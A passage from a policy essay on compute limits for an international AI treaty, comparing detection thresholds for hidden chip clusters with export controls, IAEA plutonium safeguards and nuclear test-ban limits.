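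Technology doesn't fully explain the increases. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, doubted the official reasons. GAO's *Export Controls*, which summarises a report from September 1998, found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the foreign market and had to obey American rules. Countries such as China still couldn't freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO asked for better analysis to justify the jump to 190,000. American manufacturers had an interest in a higher limit, and officials raised it without showing that the increase was necessary.

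A worse flaw was that the unit rated one machine at a time. Another GAO report titled *Export Controls* called the system "ineffective" because a buyer could exceed the limit by linking many unrestricted computers. The unit introduced in 2006 counts 64-bit operations and weights vector processors, which specialised supercomputers used, three times as heavily as ordinary ones. That exempted many ordinary machines, but buyers could still link them.

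The MIRI draft avoids the problem of linked machines by adding up all the chips in a cluster. Faster hardware would still be a problem, because an office computer will eventually contain 16 H100-equivalents. Raising the limit, as was done in the 1990s, would be dangerous here because training methods are improving too.

Manufacturers could also argue against export controls on computers by warning that foreign competitors would make any sale they lost. That argument would be weaker under a treaty, because only competitors in countries outside it could make those sales.

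### Eight kilograms of plutonium

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has called 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the agency's definition, which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This amount allows for material lost in manufacturing and is more than the minimum needed for an explosion, so a country with 7 kilograms might still be able to make a bomb. Inspectors use the figure to decide how large a loss they must be able to detect.

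Inspectors must also notice a diversion of nuclear material in time. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces the agency's rule that detection should take about as long as a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The rule assumes that the country has already built the necessary plants and finished the rest of the bomb. Inspectors can take longer if the agency has concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities.

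The same reasoning can connect a cluster limit to the speed of inspection:

number of chips = forbidden total ÷ (operations per chip per second × detection time)

With the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP and its assumptions about the H100, this gives:

| Time inspectors need to find a hidden cluster | H100s that reach 10^24 FLOP in that time |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 390 |
| 90 days | 130 |
| 1 year | 32 |
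| 2 years | 16 |

For the draft's ban on post-training, which starts at 10^23 FLOP, the numbers are ten times lower. An inspectorate that could reliably find any hidden cluster within 90 days could let clusters of just under 130 chips go undeclared without allowing anyone to train a forbidden new model. The calculation shows that better detection could allow a higher limit, but it can't justify one for now because nobody has shown that they can find a cluster that small at all.

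Such a number is easier to set for plutonium than for computing power. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly, whereas the computing power needed for a given model may fall by two-thirds in a year. Inspectors can also weigh and seal plutonium. Even so, measurements can be too imprecise to meet the standard. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, could disappear within the margin of error. The IAEA still uses the number as a target, although its inspectors may not meet it at the largest plants.

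### Whether to choose a number now

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. In August the Institute for Progress responded by arguing for early preparation. It wants the government to specify which kinds of automated research would be too risky, and to set thresholds at which companies would shift staff and computing power to safety work or to making existing AI more widely useful.

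One of the institute's arguments applies to thresholds in general. People who doubt that AI research will ever speed up dramatically may accept a rule for that event because they never expect the rule to bind them. Once research has sped up, the same rule would place a heavy burden on somebody. The institute also fears that a frightened public would demand something cruder in a crisis, such as a ban on new data centres. Fist, Khan and colleagues go further in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, writing that their approach will be "impossible to implement" without preparation now.

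Much of that preparation concerns verification. The institute proposes a consortium of government and industry to build and test the technology, prizes for inventors, hardware on which researchers can test their methods, and a data centre designed so that outsiders can check everything it does. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without the other country's help. Researchers need at least a rough idea of how much computing they must detect, because a sensor designed for a 100-megawatt site is little use for finding 16 chips in a warehouse.

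However, the institute's thresholds concern research activities, not FLOP or chips, so its report doesn't support any particular computing limit. The institute is also unsure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, and warns against creating a regulator that somebody could misuse.

Companies want a number early because a firm about to order 50,000 chips needs to know whether it will be allowed to use them. An early number also lets a rival plan how to evade it. Diplomats need a text before a crisis leaves them no time to write one, but the 1974 negotiators managed with a blank space where the limit would go. Negotiators on AI could likewise agree on how to count operations, which chips to include and what inspectors may see, and set the limit later.

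Leaving the threshold blank would avoid giving a guess too much authority. California and New York adopted 10^26 operations from Biden's revoked executive order, although Hooker had found no justification for the figure. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests lasted too. The 1974 treaty that set it committed the United States and the Soviet Union to keep negotiating towards a complete ban. President Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions to the weaker agreement. The two countries never lowered the limit, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not come into force. Later presidents opposed further limits anyway, so the 150-kiloton limit may not have caused the deadlock, but it gave them a modest agreement to discuss instead.

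Setting a limit before it can be verified also risks false accusations, and the test ban suggests that this risk depends on more than where the limit is set. American officials accused the other side of violations after adopting a correction they knew to be too small, while the treaty's procedure for sharing data was still awaiting ratification. A computing treaty could require governments to exchange calibration data from the day they signed, and forbid penalties based on a single estimate. These rules would not stop an official who wanted to find a violation, but they would give other officials better grounds to disagree.

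### Starting high and lowering the limit

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested lowering the limit in stages, so that the two countries would not have to choose between an unverifiable limit and none. They would first ban tests above 10 kilotons, which seismologists could already monitor well, while building a network designed to monitor tests of 1 or 2 kilotons. After some years of experience, they would lower the limit to whatever the network could reliably detect.

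Governments might apply this approach to computing by first requiring owners to declare sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, then those above 1,000 once inspectors had shown that they could find them. Governments could test this by hiding clusters of known size and counting how many the inspectors found. A government would have less to fear from a false accusation, because the legal limit would stay within what the evidence could support. The MIRI drafters considered a phase-in that would have taken weeks, not years.

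A staged limit on nuclear tests could wait for seismologists to get better at detecting them, because a 10-kiloton explosion was no more powerful in 1995 than in 1988. Suppose that AI training methods became three times as efficient each year, and that inspectors needed five years to get from detecting clusters of 10,000 chips to detecting clusters of 1,000. Methods would then be 243 times as efficient, but the largest cluster that could escape detection would be only ten times smaller. Its owner could train a model that would originally have needed 24 times as much computing as the limit allowed.
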